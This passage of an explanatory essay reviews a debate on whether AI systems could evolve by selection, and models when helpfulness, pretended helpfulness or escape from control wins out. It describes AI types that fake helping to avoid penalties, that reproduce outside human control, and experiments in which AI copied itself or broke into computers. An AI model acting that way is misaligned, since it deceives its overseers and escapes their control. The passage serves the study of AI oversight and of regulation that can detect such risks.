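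The three researchers also argue that evolving AI could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. Their example is the rabies virus, which is very simple but manipulates the mammals it infects (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). AI and people need some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually take some that people depend on. Both points concern AI that already reproduces without control, and Boudry agrees that such AI would be dangerous.

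### When many people do the choosing

Even in a breeder scenario, nobody chooses alone. Different people affect how widely an AI system spreads, and they want different things.

| Who selects | What they decide | Traits this may favour |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Which models to release and build on | Obedience, high test scores, early release |
| Users | Which assistants to keep and recommend | Usefulness, agreeableness |
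| Online platforms | Which systems and outputs to promote | Holding people's attention |
| People who modify downloaded weights | Which versions to fine-tune and publish | Whatever suits their own purpose |
| Attackers | Which tools to reuse and share | Ability to do damage |

Later choices about which AI systems to copy can reverse the effect of earlier ones. Suppose developers are twice as likely to release a candid version of an assistant as a flattering one, but users then make three times as many copies of each released flattering version as of each released candid one. On average, a flattering version considered for release will then produce 1.5 times as many copies as a candid one, even though the developers selected against flattery.

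Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry disagrees, because thousands of farmers and dog owners also selected crops and animals independently, often without a plan, and medieval wheat is still considered domesticated. He adds that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one selfish type, just as dog breeds became very different from one another.

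This argument works only if the breeders' tastes have little in common. Suppose people want very different things, but all copy flattering assistants 2% more often than other assistants. After 100 rounds of copying, flattering assistants will be about seven times as common relative to the rest. Darwin called this unconscious selection, because people keep the individuals they like best without intending to change the breed. Boudry himself describes today's AI systems as helpful "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic".

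Boudry compares AI bred by attackers or attention-seeking platforms to cigarettes, which tobacco companies deliberately made addictive. He sees no reason to call the product selfish, because the harm comes from human intentions. The source of the harm matters for assigning blame, but it doesn't change whether the trait spreads. When there are many breeders and none of them can stop a trait that most would rather not have, they are in practice an ecosystem.

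### Whether imperfect control makes things worse

Antibiotics kill most bacteria, and the survivors tend to be resistant. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI will likewise select for the ability to get around the control. Boudry accepts this for feral AI, which he expects would be hard to eradicate.

He doesn't expect a catastrophe, however. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning for good. He thinks well-behaved AI could help hunt down feral AI. But programmers made almost all of the improvements to computer viruses, so the history of these viruses is weak evidence about replicators that can improve by themselves.

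Whether control backfires also depends on what it costs an AI system to get around it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a companion to their paper on the speed of adaptation, compare four types of AI:

- The self-directed type uses all its resources to make copies of itself.
- The compliant type spends 10% of its resources on helping people.
- The display type spends 15% on looking helpful without helping.
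- The escape type spends 20% on reproducing outside human control.

When people judge an AI to be self-directed, they penalise it by cutting the number of its copies. They misjudge 10% of the compliant and self-directed AI, but never catch the other two types. The table shows each type's copies as a share of those a self-directed type would leave without penalties.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Winner |
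|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Compliance is the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, selfishness still has an advantage. Above it, the penalty harms compliant AI systems that people have misjudged so much that pretending becomes the better strategy.

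By the same formulas, control need not be perfect. If people misjudged only 5% of cases instead of 10%, compliant AI would win at any penalty above about 11%, including the maximum. More accurate judgement therefore helps more here than harsher punishment. But Lo and Zhao fix in advance how much effort pretending takes, and an evolving population could discover easier ways to pretend. If pretending ever took less effort than helping, no penalty would make compliance win.

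### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry also wrote to the journal, arguing that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI was to dangerous evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

A fault can spread without anyone selecting for it if it comes with abilities that people want. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Developers could then copy the system to millions of users, who would encounter the failure within days.

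The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to do so. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. The ability to self-copy does remove one obstacle, but to evolve, such systems would also need heritable differences, for example in their memories, adapters or instructions.

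When all this might happen is mostly a matter of judgement. Müller and colleagues note that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's, but this is weak evidence because both rely on much the same comparison with biology. They also appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This supports adopting cheap safeguards now. Müller and colleagues go further and want governments to act on the worst outcome any expert considers possible, but the passage they quote doesn't require this.

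Müller and colleagues also disagreed with Boudry, partly because of a misunderstanding, about their original paper's warning of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the coronavirus had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have bred AI from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that scientists knew before the pandemic how such diseases could emerge, and that stricter regulation could have limited the risk.

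### When helping people leaves more copies

In the same paper, Lo and Zhao build the kind of model Cowen had asked for. In the model, an AI lineage consists of many copies that share weights and infrastructure. In each generation, a copy either uses everything it earns to make more copies or gives up a share c of its earnings to help people. The inherited trait is f, the probability of helping.

In each generation, a shock such as a power failure or a fault in the shared weights hits the whole lineage with probability p. After a shock, the lineage's copies leave offspring only if someone restores them. People may prefer to restore copies that have been helpful.

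Helping people spreads as a trait only if people direct their support to the AI systems that helped. Suppose AI makes people richer, and they then restore all AI systems equally. Lineages that never helped benefit as much as the others without spending resources on helping, so selection favours them.

In the simplest case, people restore only helpful copies and the lineage can't restore itself. The number of offspring is then proportional to f after a shock and to 1 − cf in a normal generation. Apart from constants, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

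p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

If p is no greater than c, a lineage grows fastest when f = p/c, where f is the share of the time it helps, p is the share of generations with a shock, and c is the share of a copy's resources that helping takes. If shocks come in 2% of generations and helping takes 10% of a copy's resources, the fastest-growing lineage helps 20% of the time. A lineage that never helps dies out in the first shock, and one that always helps grows too slowly between shocks.

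Now suppose that people make mistakes and restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. Suppose also that the lineage can restore some copies itself, and let h be its capacity to do so as a share of people's capacity. The best value is then

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. With the same p and c, the formula gives:

| People's accuracy (s) | AI's own capacity (h) | How often the winning lineage helps |
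|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | Never |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 21% | Never |

Helpfulness disappears long before AI systems become independent of people. Once a lineage can restore about a fifth of its lost copies itself, selection no longer favors helpfulness, however accurately people choose which copies to restore. Growth in the number of copies has a similar effect if people can restore only a fixed number, because each copy's share of human support shrinks.

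Rewards in normal times work much better than rescue after shocks. If people also give helpful copies extra resources, worth a fraction B of what a copy normally earns, selection favours lineages that always help whenever

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

At 95% accuracy, a reward of about 11% is enough, while at 60% accuracy it would have to be 50%. This supports Cowen's idea that AI will evolve to please the people who choose what to copy, but only if those people can tell real help from a good impression.

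People may stop checking which AI systems have really helped, because checking takes time and money while everyone may share the benefits. In the model, people who check therefore leave fewer descendants than people who don't, unless they keep enough of the benefit for themselves. Human inheritance is a strange way to represent this, since laws and companies change much faster than human populations do. But the problem is real, because a company that pays for careful evaluation also helps competitors that pay nothing for it.

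Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that all other AI activity lowers it, and that both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally strong and AI's influence has no limit, people do well in the long run only if AI helps more than half the time. Otherwise, an AI population that can outgrow the human population without human support eventually drives people to extinction. Much of this danger comes from the assumption that AI does harm whenever it isn't helping, which is hardly true of a program that only earns money for its owner.

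In the model, an AI population that depends entirely on people to restore it after shocks can't drive them to extinction, as long as its influence on them has an upper limit. As people become fewer, they restore fewer copies, and the AI population collapses after the next shocks.

In another version, people's capacity to restore AI grows with the human population, so AI becomes more helpful as the population grows and less helpful as it shrinks. Chance then strongly affects the outcome. In 52% of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for lasting population growth.

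Good behaviour may also fade slowly after people stop enforcing it. In three simulated cases with 50 AI generations per human generation, AI still helped at least 87% of the time on average during the first human generation after controls ended. In the long run, the rates were 48%, 38% and 20%, and the last was below the level people needed. Lo and Zhao caution that many of the model's quantities are still difficult to estimate, so its thresholds are not forecasts.

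### What inherited learning changes

In this model, each type's probability of helping is fixed, so a population changes only because some types leave more copies than others. Real developers also retrain their models, and the copies inherit the changes. The HUN-REN Centre's summary lists this inheritance of acquired traits as one reason AI could evolve faster than organisms.

Developer updates can quickly spread a harmful habit or remove it. Suppose one AI system in 10,000 has a harmful habit that gives it 5% more copies per generation than the others. Selection alone would need about 190 generations to spread the habit to half of the systems. If a developer's main model picked up the habit in training, every copy would have it after the next update. Another update could remove it from every copy, but selection would work against that correction for as long as the habit brought more copies.

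Correction eliminates a trait only if it is frequent enough to outweigh selection. In Harris's example, deceptive programs left 1.4 times as many copies as honest ones. If retraining made a share u of the deceptive copies honest in each generation, the ratio of deceptive to honest copies would initially change by a factor of 1.4 × (1 − u). Deception would die out only if u were more than about 29%. At lower rates, some deception would persist indefinitely despite the retraining.

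Boudry points out that AI companies already retrain models when they find deceptive behaviour, which puts that behaviour at a disadvantage. But this works only if someone notices the fault, and a harmful trait can spread unnoticed. For example, a student model can pick up a preference from lists of numbers that a teacher model generated.

A correction may not reach every copy that has a harmful trait. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for all users at once. When people have downloaded the weights, each of them has to install the correction, and those who like the old behaviour won't. Skill files have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues compared skill files with similar names and found that most had a better version elsewhere. Inherited learning therefore gives developers more control over how AI systems evolve when they also control the copies.

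### Measuring whether AI can evolve

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want AI reproduction to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry thinks governments should probably ban AI agents that replicate in the wild. Either rule would require regulators to recognise when a system has become able to evolve.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers assess this separately from how capable a model is. They would check the whole agent system for five properties:

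- It can create new copies or instances by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting its code, fine-tuning or merging.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, market success or survival.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser, a command line or rented computers.

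An agent can change in heritable ways while its weights stay fixed, so it makes sense to look at the whole system. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, a system that revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record where each version's prompts, memories, adapters and merges came from. If someone found a harmful trait, these records would show which other versions might have inherited it.

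They would then allow release only under fixed conditions. An agent could not obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, developers would have to be able to revoke each variant, and tests would have to show before release that people could shut the agent down.

These conditions are clear, but most are prohibitions rather than measured thresholds. The five properties also don't distinguish breeding from ecosystem selection. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine has most of them but is a form of breeding. Assessors would also need to check whether copying continues without human approval.

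An AI agent's population can grow on its own if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy without human approval before it stops running. If the average is below one, the population shrinks unless people keep making more copies. Epidemiologists use the same threshold to judge whether an infection will spread. Developers could estimate this average in a sealed test environment before release, although the result might not hold on the open internet. They could also measure how many altered copies still work and how reliably those copies pass on their alterations. Without heritable changes, a growing population of agents could still do harm, but it would not evolve new ways of doing so.
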